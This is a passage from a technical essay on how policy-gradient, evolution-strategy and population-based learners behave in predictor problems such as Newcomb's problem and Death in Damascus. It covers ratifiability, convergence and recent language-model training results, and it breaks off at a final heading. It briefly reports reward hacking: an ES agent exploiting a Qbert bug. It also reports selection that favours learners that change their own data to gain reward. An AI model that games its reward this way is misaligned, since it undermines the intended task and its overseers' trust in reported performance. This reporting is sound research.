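ES scores individual parameter vectors but keeps only the centre, a weighted average that it may never have tested. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested an older form of ES from the 1970s that discards the worse policies. In each round it ran 798 altered copies of a network with 1.7 million parameters, picked the best 50 and moved the centre to their weighted mean. On eight Atari games with three runs each, it did significantly better than the OpenAI method in 9 of 24 comparisons, worse in 7 and about the same in 8. In Qbert it also found a previously unknown bug that gave it a huge score, so ES can exploit flaws in a reward too.

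A genetic algorithm instead keeps the best individuals and fills the next generation with mutated copies of them, sometimes after mixing two parents. Without mixing, every survivor is a policy that the predictor has read and that earned its reward. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor reads each individual, those with a higher probability of one-boxing earn more and are copied more. If the predictor reads one common policy for all of them, those with a higher probability of two-boxing earn more and are copied more.

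Population-based training combines selection with ordinary learning. Several learners train in parallel, usually by policy gradients, and copies of the stronger ones periodically replace the weaker. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learners that gain reward by changing the data or environment they will face. In its version of population-based training, the worst 20% of learners receive both the parameters and the hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) of the best 20%. The paper points out that this selection step, the outer loop of training, can therefore select directly for parameters that cause such changes.

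| Method | What earns the reward | What the method carries forward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | One action | A higher or lower probability of that action |
| Evolution strategies | One altered parameter vector | A new centre, averaged over many vectors |
| Genetic algorithm | One parameter vector | Mutated copies of the best vectors |
| Population-based training | A learner after some training | Its parameters, usually with altered settings |

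In Newcomb's problem, the gradient updates and the selection step in population-based training can push policies in opposite directions. Suppose two learners start with a one-boxing probability of p = 0.9 and use the standard policy-gradient estimator, one with a step size of 1 and the other with 0.1. After five average updates, the first one-boxes 12% of the time and earns 5.6, while the second one-boxes 88% of the time and earns 9.4. Selection copies the second learner, whose policy has changed less, and this slows the shift toward two-boxing but doesn't reverse it. Selection can reverse the shift only if some learners drift toward one-boxing by chance and selection happens often enough to copy them before the gradient updates move them back.

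### From Atari games to language models

The 2017 results mainly showed that ES could compete with reinforcement learning. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores. On Atari, one hour of ES used about as much computation as the published one-day runs of A3C, a standard actor-critic method. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28, and it needed 3 to 10 times as much game data to match A3C on most games. These networks had at most a few million parameters, and many researchers expected the method to fail on much larger ones.

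In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies (ES) to train all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used only 30 altered copies per round, where earlier work had used 10,000 or more. The main task was Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better of two versions of GRPO (a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question). Every method used the same number of training examples. The gap is more convincing because PPO and GRPO had their settings tuned for each model and ES did not, but Countdown is a single narrow task.

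Later comparisons found a smaller and different advantage. Ba and colleagues matched the amount of computation, with 32 altered models per update for ES and 8 answers per question for GRPO. They measured how often one answer was right and how often at least one of 32 was. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on hard mathematics, the averages were:

| | One answer | At least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|
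| Before training | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| GRPO | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| ES | 49.9% | 78.9% |

GRPO gained more on single answers, while ES did slightly better when the model had many attempts. ES didn't always help; one 7-billion-parameter model's single-answer average fell from 60.1% to 59.6%.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, report the same pattern for models of up to 32 billion parameters. On three mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ES failed 24 problems that the base model had solved, compared with 106 for a publicly available model trained by reinforcement learning. The ES model also solved 84 problems that the base model had failed, compared with 52 for the other model. Other researchers had trained the reinforcement learning model, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The paper also shares several authors with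 the one by Qiu and colleagues.

It is still unexplained why such small populations work. Ba and colleagues found that using 16 altered copies instead of 64 lowered reward by 0.035 for a half-billion-parameter model but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion, so larger models may need fewer copies. Even so, *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes standard ES as often needing substantial GPU time. It also mentions EGGROLL, a method that uses a compressed form of noise so that many altered models can run together.

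Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied population-based training to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They compared eight cooperating learners with eight independent ones, giving both groups the same hardware and training time. The learners were models of 4 or 9 billion parameters, trained by policy gradients between rounds of selection. A learner that lagged far behind copied a stronger one, while one that lagged a little only had its settings altered. The cooperating group had higher average test results on all four benchmarks, which covered puzzles, mixed reasoning tasks and software tool use. When the initial settings were poor, the cooperating group kept improving while the independent learners lost their early gains.

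None of these language-model studies includes a predictor that responds to the model's policy. Their rewards depend on an answer's correctness or length, so the same answer gets the same reward whatever the model's parameters are. The reported differences between ES and policy gradients must therefore come from smoothing, exploration or noise, and are not evidence about the difference in sign that arises in Newcomb's problem.

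Two related uses come closer to Newcomb's problem, though neither tests it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to train a model on the relation between its answer to a question and its answer about that answer. As with a sampling predictor, the reward depends on two outputs of one policy, and ES rates the altered model on the pair. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains a network that decides how an agent should change its policy while its opponents are learning. It borrows from ES by adding normal noise with σ = 0.3 to each proposed change.

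Running such a test on a language model would require care about which parameters the predictor reads. To save memory, Qiu and colleagues store only the random seed for each altered model. Their program adds the noise to the parameters, runs the model and then subtracts the noise, so the altered model exists only during its evaluation. A predictor that read the last saved copy would be reading the centre, and ES would then learn to two-box.

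## When is it best to randomize?

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that samples the policy, a learner that follows the full gradient ends up close to a policy that always takes the same action. In some other predictor environments, the best policy has to randomize, and every deterministic policy does much worse. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy never has to randomize.

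### Why a Markov decision process doesn't need it

In a Markov decision process with one state, the expected return is Σ_a π(a) r(a), a weighted average of the rewards. This average can't exceed the largest reward, so no mixture of actions does better than always taking the best one. A mixture can do equally well if several actions tie for the largest reward.

With several states, the policy also affects where the agent spends its time. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a policy by the share of time p(w,a) that the agent spends in state w taking action a. The average reward per step is Σ p(w,a) R(w,a), which is linear in those shares. The agent must enter each state as often as it leaves, which is also a linear condition on the shares, so the possible shares form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. A linear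 function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) gives a similar result for discounted rewards. If the agent changes its behaviour in only one state, and can identify that state, the return is a ratio of two linear functions of the action probabilities there. Such a ratio has no peak at intermediate probabilities, so some deterministic choice in that state is at least as good as any mixture.

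Both results require the agent to know which state it is in. In an example from Montúfar and colleagues, states 1 and 2 look identical to the agent. The action that matches the state's number pays +1 and moves the agent to a random state. The other action pays −1 and leaves it where it is. An agent that always takes action 1 gets stuck the first time it lands in state 2, and loses 1 per step from then on. An agent that tosses a coin at every step averages 0. An agent that remembered its last action could alternate between the two actions and average 1/3 without any randomness.

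A sampling predictor puts the policy in a similar position, because the policy can't tell the predictor's call from the agent's and gives the same probabilities both times. With two actions,

J(p) = p² M(1,1) + p(1 − p) [M(1,2) + M(2,1)] + (1 − p)² M(2,2)

where p is the probability of action 1. This curve peaks strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when its slope is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1. That happens when the average of the two mismatch payoffs is higher than both of the match payoffs. In the 10/0/15/5 game the mismatches average 7.5, which is above 5 but below 10, so the best policy is deterministic.

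### Death in Damascus

Bell and colleagues use a problem from Gibbard and Harper as their example of one that requires randomizing. Death is coming for the agent tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and dies if Death is in the same city. Death has already decided where to go, based on a prediction of the agent's policy. In the Newcomblike decision process for this problem, the reward is 10 if the agent and Death are in different cities and 0 otherwise. Death's city is sampled from the agent's policy, independently of the agent's own choice.

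Let p now be the probability of staying in Damascus. Staying pays 10 when Death goes to Aleppo, so its action value is 10(1 − p), and the action value of fleeing is 10p. The expected return is

J(p) = p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p)

| Probability of Damascus, p | q of Damascus | q of Aleppo | J | Slope from the standard estimator | True slope of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
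| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | +6 | +12 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | −6 | −12 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |

The even mix earns 5, and always going to the same city earns 0. Because the payoff matrix is symmetric, the standard estimator moves toward the even mix from either side, like the full gradient but at half the speed. In versions where one city has a lower payoff than the other, the two methods can converge to different policies. The even mix is also the only ratifiable policy, because an agent more likely to go to one city has a reason to prefer the other, and this reason disappears only at p = 0.5.

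The agent gains more by randomizing when the predictor is more accurate. Suppose Death has the imperfect predictor from the 10/0/11/1 game, which samples the policy with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise tosses a coin. Always going to the same city then earns 10(1 − α) on average, while the even mix earns 5 for any α. The agent therefore gains 4 by randomizing at α = 0.9 and nothing at α = 0.5.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent, which compares candidate policies on a grid, also behaves optimally in Death in Damascus, though they give no figures for it. The grid can be coarse because J is flat near its peak. A policy with p = 0.45 still earns 4.95.

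At the best policy in Death in Damascus, both actions have the same value, but this isn't true of optimal mixtures in general. Bell and colleagues give an example in which action 1 always gives 1 more reward than action 2, and both actions have a penalty of 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of action 1. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from an even mix. The return is J = p − 100(p − ½)², which peaks at about 0.50 when p = 0.505. Action 1 is still better by 1 there, so the standard estimator keeps pushing p upward until the policy always takes action 1, where the return is −24.

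### A box that fills at 90%

Randomizing can also be best in Newcomb's problem if the predictor applies a cutoff instead of sampling. For example, with the 10/0/15/5 payoffs, the predictor might read the exact probability of one-boxing, p, and fill the opaque box only if p is at least 0.9. At or above the cutoff, the agent earns 10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 5p. Below it, the box is empty and the agent earns 5(1 − p).

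| Probability of one-boxing, p | Opaque box | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 10 |
| 0.95 | Full | 10.25 |
| 0.90 | Full | 10.5 |
| 0.89 | Empty | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | Empty | 2.5 |
| 0 | Empty | 5 |

The best policy one-boxes exactly 90% of the time. It earns 10.5, compared with 10 for always one-boxing, because the agent collects the extra 5 in a tenth of its games without changing the prediction.

A standard policy-gradient learner passes straight through this policy, as it does when the cutoff is one half, because its estimated slope is −5 everywhere. Starting from p = 0.95, with a softmax policy and a step size of 0.1, a learner following the average update reaches the cutoff in about 23 steps. Its expected return rises from 10.25 to 10.5 on the way, drops to about 0.5 once it passes the cutoff, and then climbs toward 5 as it shifts to two-boxing.

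The full gradient doesn't help here, because the exact derivative of J is also −5 on both sides of the cutoff. Always one-boxing earns 5 more than always two-boxing, but integrating the derivative from p = 0 to p = 1 gives 5 less. The missing 10 is the jump at 0.9, where J has no derivative. A method that compares policies on either side of the cutoff can find the jump, as evolution strategies do when their perturbations are wide enough.

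If the predictor fills the box only when p is strictly above 0.9, there is no best policy. The same is true of the rule that fills it whenever one-boxing is more likely than not. The loss is small in practice, since an agent can get as close to a payoff of 10.5 as it likes.

A predictor that can't read p exactly removes most of the advantage. Suppose it runs the policy several times and fills the box if at least 90% of the runs one-box:

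| How the predictor judges p | Best probability of one-boxing | J |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs | 0.994 | 10.01 |
| 100 runs | 0.959 | 10.18 |
| Exact reading | 0.900 | 10.5 |

With few runs, an agent near the cutoff often gets an unlucky sample and finds the box empty, so it needs a wide safety margin. The return is also smooth now, and its slope reflects the cutoff. With 100 runs, the true slope at p = 0.9 is about +127, but the standard estimate is still −5.

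Not knowing the cutoff has a similar effect. A commenter on *a solvable newcomblike problem part 1 of 3* considered a predictor with its own money at stake, couldn't say whether it would set the cutoff at one half or at about 10/11, and decided just to one-box. That is close to the right answer for the 10/0/15/5 payoffs. If the two cutoffs are equally likely, one-boxing just over half the time earns about 7.5 on average, while one-boxing with probability 10/11 earns about 10.45. If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95, the agent's best policy is to one-box 95% of the time, which meets every possible cutoff and earns 10.25.

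### A cutoff that comes from the other side's interests

A predictor pursuing its own interests can produce a seemingly arbitrary cutoff at 90%. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that asks Alice for a loan on behalf of its owner, Bob. If she lends and the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain 20. If she lends and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. If she walks out, both get 0. Alice can pay 2 to learn the robot's probability of cooperating, c, but not which action it will take.

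Once she knows c, Alice lends if 20c is at least 100(1 − c), so her cutoff is c = 5/6, or about 83%. A robot that always cooperates earns Bob 20, but one that cooperates 5/6 of the time also gets the loan and earns him about 33.

But Alice's expected profit from lending to this robot is zero, and inspecting it costs her 2, so she has no reason to inspect. If she doesn't, Bob does best to send a robot that always defects, so she walks out and both get nothing. Kovařík and colleagues show that this is the only equilibrium. The value of randomizing at a cutoff therefore depends on the predictor continuing to inspect the policy. In a Newcomblike decision process it always does, because the predictor's rule is fixed.

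The outcome improves if Alice can also offer a safer loan, which pays each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and pays her −25 and Bob 25 if it defects. She switches to the safer loan when c falls below about 88%. That loan is worth much less to Bob, so he doesn't lower c any further. Alice now expects about 5.9 from the full loan, which is more than the cost of inspecting. In one equilibrium, Bob usually sends the robot with c ≈ 88% and occasionally sends one that always defects, and both sides profit if the cost of inspection is low enough.

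The calculation assumes that Alice lends when she is indifferent. Kovařík and colleagues concede that she might not, but point out that Bob could then raise c slightly. The same difficulty arises with the strict cutoff at 0.9.

### Predictors that see the draw or punish randomizing

Randomizing helps in Death in Damascus only if Death can't see the result of the draw. If he has the agent's random seed, he knows which city it will choose, and every policy earns 0. If he learns the draw with probability c and otherwise predicts by sampling from the policy, the return is (1 − c) × 20p(1 − p). The even mix is still best for any c below 1, but it earns only 5(1 − c).

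Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A robot that picks each move with probability one third is safe from an opponent who learns its probabilities, but loses every game to an opponent who can predict its draws. If the owner instead rolls a die before each game and sends a robot that plays only rock, only paper or only scissors, the moves are just as varied over many games, but an opponent who reads the robot's probabilities wins every time.

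Randomizing helps only if the random draw happens after the predictor has read the policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent that tosses a coin once to choose a city and then installs a program that always goes there earns 0 if Death reads the program. An evolution strategy that tests only deterministic policies has the same problem, since each policy it tests always goes to one city and earns 0.

Keeping the draw private can matter for reasons other than avoiding the predictor. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Bob must keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can predict the robot's random draws, she can predict the password and take the money, so Bob won't deal with her. If she can learn only its probabilities, a random password is safe. They prove that in some games, reading the other player's probabilities makes a better outcome possible for both sides, while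 reading the actual draw doesn't.

Other predictors penalize randomizing instead of predicting its outcome. Nozick stipulates that the opaque box is empty for anyone who randomizes, which blocks an exploit described in the online post *Cheating Omega*. An agent with "quantum dice", whose outcome nobody can predict, one-boxes just over half the time against a predictor that predicts whichever act is more likely. The box is always full, so the agent averages nearly $500 more than it would by always one-boxing. The post concludes that with such dice, Newcomb's problem is no longer Newcomblike, which is true for this predictor but not for one that samples the policy. Against the second predictor, an agent that one-boxes 50.1% of the time averages $501,499, compared with $1,000,000 for always one-boxing.

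Nozick's penalty for randomizing is far larger than necessary. An agent can gain at most $500 by randomizing against that predictor, so a $500 fine would be enough to make always one-boxing the best policy. With the 10/0/15/5 payoffs and a cutoff of 0.9, a fine above 0.5 would be enough. A large penalty also hurts learning programs, because it applies even to agents that randomize only to learn.

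### Exploration noise

Learning programs randomize for reasons unrelated to the best policy. For example, an ε-greedy agent takes the action it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε and tries the others with probability ε. This slightly lowers reward during training in a Markov decision process and is otherwise harmless, but in a predictor environment the predictor may respond to the randomness.

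Suppose ε is 0.15 and the predictor fills the box if the agent one-boxes at least 90% of the time, exploration included. A search over the two greedy choices gets these returns:

| Greedy choice | Probability of one-boxing with exploration | J with exploration | J after exploration stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.85 | 0.75 | 10 |
| Both boxes | 0.15 | 4.25 | 5 |

Exploration makes a policy that would otherwise one-box miss the cutoff, so the box is empty and two-boxing scores higher. The search compares whole policies and measures their returns correctly, but it picks the option that is worse once exploration stops. If the predictor copies only the greedy choice, the one-boxer earns 10.75, more than the best policy can earn when the predictor also reads the exploration.

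An ε-greedy agent is also badly suited to problems that require randomizing. Bell and colleagues assume that ε shrinks toward zero, so the agent takes one action almost all the time. It therefore can't settle on the best policy in Death in Damascus, which is to mix evenly.

Policy-gradient learners usually get their randomness from an entropy bonus, which adds λH(π) to the objective. The entropy H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a) is zero for a deterministic policy and highest for an even mix of actions. The policy's parameters encode this randomness, so a predictor that copies them captures it. An ε-greedy agent adds its noise in a separate step of the program, so a predictor that copies only the parameters misses it.

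In Death in Damascus the entropy bonus does no harm, because J and the entropy both peak at the even mix. Randomizing isn't optimal in the 10/0/15/5 game with a sampling predictor. There, a bonus with λ = 2 lowers the full gradient's return from nearly 10 to 9.6, because learning stops at a one-boxing probability of 92%. The same bonus raises the standard estimator's return from 5 to 5.4, because the learner settles at a one-boxing probability of 8% instead of always two-boxing.

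## Where does gradient ascent settle, and are those points ratifiable?

A learner can settle only at a stationary point, where its expected update is zero. For a softmax policy and a predictor that samples from it, the expected update to the parameter θ_a is one of the following:

- standard estimator: π(a) [(Mπ)(a) − J]
- full gradient: π(a) [((M + Mᵀ)π)(a) − 2J]

The bracket compares the entry for action a with the average entry over the policy's actions. If the policy uses every action, the brackets are all zero only when the entries are equal. The standard estimator therefore stops at a mixture of all the actions only if the entries of Mπ are equal. These entries are the action values, so any such mixture is ratifiable. The full gradient stops where the entries of (M + Mᵀ)π are equal, and these entries include the effect on the predictor.

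If M is symmetric, (M + Mᵀ)π is twice Mπ, so the two conditions pick out the same mixtures. Despite its name, Bell and colleagues' Asymmetric Death in Damascus has a symmetric M. It differs from the symmetric version of the game only in that meeting Death in Aleppo gives a return of 5 instead of 0. If the agent flees with probability f, staying is worth 10f and fleeing is worth 10(1 − f) + 5f = 10 − 5f. Both are worth 6.67 at f = 2/3, where the expected return 20f − 15f² also peaks. Either learner ends up fleeing two thirds of the time.

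Bell and colleagues tested a value-based softmax learner on this game, with a temperature that fell as n^(−α) after n rounds. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. Aleppo is worth 6.67 at the best mixture but only 5 to an agent that always goes there. Across at least 20,000 runs per setting, the learner converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough. A policy-gradient learner doesn't need such a schedule because its parameters can represent a probability of 2/3 directly.

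Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy. Without continuity, there may be none. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the agent is more likely to choose, Damascus or Aleppo, and to Damascus if the odds are even. An agent that favours either city would then do better in the other, and an agent that tosses a fair coin would do better in Aleppo. Under both learning rules, the probability of staying in Damascus falls when it is at or above one half and rises when it is below, so the learner hovers around one half without reaching a stationary point.

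### Paying to flee

The two conditions hold at different points when the payoffs aren't symmetric. In the original Death in Damascus, the agent gets 10 for escaping Death and 0 otherwise. If the journey to Aleppo subtracts 4, staying is still worth 10f, but fleeing is worth 10(1 − f) − 4 = 6 − 10f, so the expected return is J = 16f − 20f².

| Probability of fleeing, f | q of staying | q of fleeing | J | Slope from the standard estimator | True slope of J |
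|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | +6 | +16 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | +4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 10 | −4 | −4 | −14 | −24 |

The standard estimator settles at a 0.3 probability of fleeing, which is ratifiable and earns 3.0. The full gradient settles at 0.4, which earns 3.2 but is not ratifiable, because at that policy fleeing is worth 2 less than staying. Fleeing 40% of the time still earns more than fleeing 30% of the time because it sends Death to Aleppo more often, and the agent is at home the other 60% of the time.

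Up to a fare of 10, the gap in return between the best policy and the ratifiable policy widens as the fare rises. At a fare of c, the ratifiable policy flees with probability (10 − c)/20 and the best policy with probability (20 − c)/40, and the best policy earns c²/80 more. Once the fare reaches 10, the ratifiable policy never flees, so Death always finds the agent at home and it earns 0. At a fare of 12, the best policy still flees 20% of the time and earns 0.8.

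Whether the policy at f = 0.4 is ratifiable depends on whether the agent thinks it may be the predictor's sample, like the agents Cooper and colleagues study. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the sample or the real traveller would value each action at the average of its entries in Mπ and Mᵀπ. At f = 0.4 these are 4 and 2.4 for staying and 2 and 4.4 for fleeing, so both actions average 3.2 and the agent has no reason to change its mind. An agent certain that it is the real traveller would want to stay.

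Bell and colleagues also define a weaker test, which a value-based learner must pass even if it stops exploring. A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have the same action value, whatever the untried actions would earn. Every deterministic policy passes, including always one-boxing. The policy at 0.4 fails because its two actions have values 4 and 2.

The weak test also rules out the best policy in their earlier example, where both actions carry a penalty for straying from an even mix. That policy takes action 1 with probability 101/200, which makes action 1 worth 0.9975 and action 2 worth −0.0025. The only weakly ratifiable policies are the two deterministic ones, which earn −24 and −25. Each is a local minimum of the return, so a learner that must end at a weakly ratifiable policy will do terribly here.

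An ε-greedy learner also does badly in the game with the fare of 4. Bell and colleagues show that if the learner's long-run action frequencies settle, all the actions it takes a positive share of the time must earn the same when played alone. Always staying earns 0 and always fleeing earns −4, so the learner can't do both a positive share of the time. Their other conditions rule out mostly fleeing, provided the learner spreads its exploration naturally. So if the frequencies settle, the learner nearly always stays and earns about 0.

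### Stationary points that repel the learner

An agent can also be at a stationary point that it would leave after the slightest disturbance. Bell and colleagues use a coordination game as an example of a problem with several ratifiable policies. The agent and the predictor's sample each pick a or b. If both pick a, the agent gets 2. If both pick b, it gets 1, and otherwise it gets nothing. With p the probability of a, option a is worth 2p, option b is worth 1 − p, and

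J = 2p² + (1 − p)² = 3p² − 2p + 1

| Probability of a | q of a | q of b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Always a, always b and the mixture that plays a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, even though the mixture minimizes J. A learner that starts above 1/3 moves to always a and earns 2, while one that starts below 1/3 moves to always b and earns 1. Because the payoffs are symmetric, this holds for both the standard estimator and the full gradient. A learner that follows the true gradient of J avoids systematically wrong directions, but it can still settle on b if it starts in the wrong place.

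Testing whole policies doesn't necessarily help either. At p = 0.3, a search that compares p = 0.6 with p = 0 finds returns of 0.88 and 1, so it moves toward b. It finds that a is better only if it looks further, for example at p = 0.9, which earns 1.63.

With two actions and a predictor that takes one sample, the curvature of J determines whether a mixture attracts the standard learner. As p rises, the gap between the two action values changes exactly half as fast as the slope of J. If J curves downward, as it does when the agent pays to flee, making an action more likely lowers its value relative to the other, and the learner returns to the mixture. If J curves upward, as in the coordination game, making an action more likely raises its relative value, and the learner moves away. In Newcomb's problem J is a straight line and the gap is always −5, so there is no mixture at which to stop.

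Skyrms discusses a similar problem, the Nice Demon, for a person who is deliberating. A demon predicts which of two acts she will take and arranges the payoffs so that, if the prediction is correct, the first act yields 1 and the second yields 2. If it is wrong, she gets nothing. Suppose she is 90% confident that she will take the first act and that the demon predicted it. Holding the demon's prediction fixed, she values the first act at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, so she takes the first. Given what the demon arranged, it is still the better act after she has taken it. She gets 1 when she could have had 2, for the same reason that a learner starting near b does.

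### Rock-paper-scissors with a fear of losing

Bell and colleagues' Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors has three actions and a much less stable solution. The opponent picks its move with the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. When the agent and its opponent differ, they are equally likely to be either way round, so each such pair averages −4.5, and

J = −4.5 × (the probability that the two moves differ)

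The even mix earns −3, the lowest return of any policy. Every deterministic policy always draws and earns 0, the highest return. But no deterministic policy is ratifiable. For example, paper earns 1 against an opponent who always plays rock. The even mix is the only ratifiable policy.

The two learning rules disagree almost everywhere away from the even mix. Consider an agent that slightly favours rock:

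| Move | Probability | Mπ (standard estimator) | (M + Mᵀ)π (full gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.40 | −3.25 | −5.40 |
| Paper | 0.35 | −2.10 | −5.85 |
| Scissors | 0.25 | −3.65 | −6.75 |

The standard estimator favours paper, which beats the opponent's most likely move. The full gradient favours rock, the agent's most likely move, because concentrating on a single move makes draws more common. A learner that follows the full gradient ends up always playing rock and earns 0.

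Gradient ascent can be delayed on the way. If rock and paper start out equally likely and scissors less so, the probability of scissors shrinks towards zero and the learner approaches an even mix of rock and paper, which earns −2.25. This mix is a saddle point, because adding scissors lowers J while favouring either rock or paper raises it. The learner would stay there forever if rock and paper were exactly tied, but sampling noise normally breaks the tie. Once scissors has almost vanished, any lead grows by about 22% per update at a step size of 0.1, so a policy with rock at 50.1% and paper at 49.9% takes about 30 updates to reach 75% rock.

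The standard estimator doesn't settle. If the learner plays rock a little too often, paper becomes the best reply, so paper becomes more likely, then scissors, then rock again. The learner also moves further from the even mix with each cycle, because the penalty for losing is larger than the reward for winning. With a small step size, any deviation from the even mix grows about twentyfold per cycle, and a cycle takes about 600 updates at a step size of 0.01. Once the deviation is large, the learner spends long periods playing nearly pure rock, then nearly pure paper, then nearly pure scissors. In the long run, each period is about a thousand times as long as the last.

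The learner earns a higher average return because it fails to converge. It spends nearly all its time close to a policy worth 0, and its return drops briefly when it switches. If it settled on the ratifiable policy, it would earn −3 in every round.

If a loss subtracts as much as a win adds, the game becomes ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and every policy has an expected return of 0. The full gradient is then zero everywhere, so a learner that follows it never moves. The standard learner circles the even mix without approaching or leaving it, at least if its steps are infinitesimal.

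Bell and colleagues saw comparable behaviour in value-based learners. In five plotted runs of a softmax learner that valued each move at its average past reward, with a temperature of 1/log t, the probability of playing rock showed no sign of settling. In five plotted runs of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01, the learner oscillated between moves with periods that grew longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax agents whose temperature falls slowly don't converge in this game, but say they could not prove it. For policy gradients, the movement away from the even mix follows directly from the average update. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because value-based learners remember past rewards and so behave differently.

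They did prove non-convergence in another game, the Repellor Problem, where rewards depend on the policy through a product of all three action probabilities. The only ratifiable policy takes each action with equal probability, and they show that a broad class of value-based learners almost surely never settles on any policy. This even mix is also the best policy, with an expected return of about 2.03, so a learner that follows the full gradient and starts nearby converges to it. The standard estimator moves away, because near the even mix an action becomes more valuable when the agent takes it more often. In this game the curvature of J no longer predicts where the standard estimator goes, since the predictor does more than take one sample.

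### Plateaus near pure policies

Because both update formulas contain the factor π(a), every pure policy, good or bad, is stationary in the limit. The parameter of an action with almost no probability hardly changes, and neither does the parameter of the dominant action, because that action's value is nearly equal to J. A softmax learner can therefore stay near a pure policy for a very long time, as happens in Newcomb's problem when the learner starts by one-boxing 99.9% of the time.

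The same effect causes the long stays in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a learner plays paper almost all the time, with rock having practically disappeared. Scissors now earns 1 and paper earns 0, but how quickly the learner responds depends on how often it still plays scissors. The table shows roughly how many average updates it takes to bring scissors to 50%, with a step size of 0.1:

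| Initial probability of scissors | Standard policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 4,800 | 48 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 71 |

The natural gradient removes the factor π(a), so the waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability. The learner still cycles, and each stay is about ten times as long as the one before, compared with a thousand times for the standard policy gradient. Someone who watched either learner for a limited time could easily conclude that it had converged.

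Comparing answers within a group can produce a plateau for another reason. The online post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training the language model Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the copy 2. If the model cooperates with probability p, its expected return is p, but defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the copy does. The game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with smaller prizes.

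Training scored each answer in a group of 16 by its average result against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. Whenever a group contains both kinds of answer, the defectors score 17/15, or about 1.13, more than the cooperators, however many of each there are. If all 16 answers agree, their scores are equal and the update is zero. A model that cooperates 99% of the time produces a uniform group about 85% of the time.

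The experiment used 32 prompts, chosen so that the model's initial cooperation rate varied, and converged after 70 updates. It is the closest published test of the prediction that standard policy gradients learn to two-box. It also examined the model's stated views. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 decision theory questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way. The post stresses that the setup was deliberately simplified to make the effect easy to observe, and it does not estimate the effect's size in ordinary training.

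### Step size

Large steps can prevent convergence even near a stable point. In the game with a fare of 4, let θ again be the difference between the softmax parameters of the two actions. Near its resting point of 0.3, the standard estimator's average updates converge for any step size below about 2.3. The full gradient changes direction more sharply around 0.4, so its updates converge there only for step sizes below about 0.87.

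With a step size of 1, the standard learner still settles at 0.3 and earns 3.0. The full-gradient learner overshoots and ends up alternating between fleeing 26% and 51% of the time. It earns 2.9 on average, less than the standard learner, which uses the wrong gradient. With a step size of 0.5, the full-gradient learner settles at 0.4 and earns 3.2. The correct gradient's advantage in this game is only 0.2, so a badly chosen step size can cancel it.

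In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, any fixed step size makes the standard learner spiral outward instead of circling the even mix. Each update moves in a straight line tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly further out. At a step size of 0.1, the distance from the even mix grows by about 6% per lap. Random sampling also keeps a learner with a fixed step size wandering around even a stable resting point.

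### Does a rational choice have to be ratifiable?

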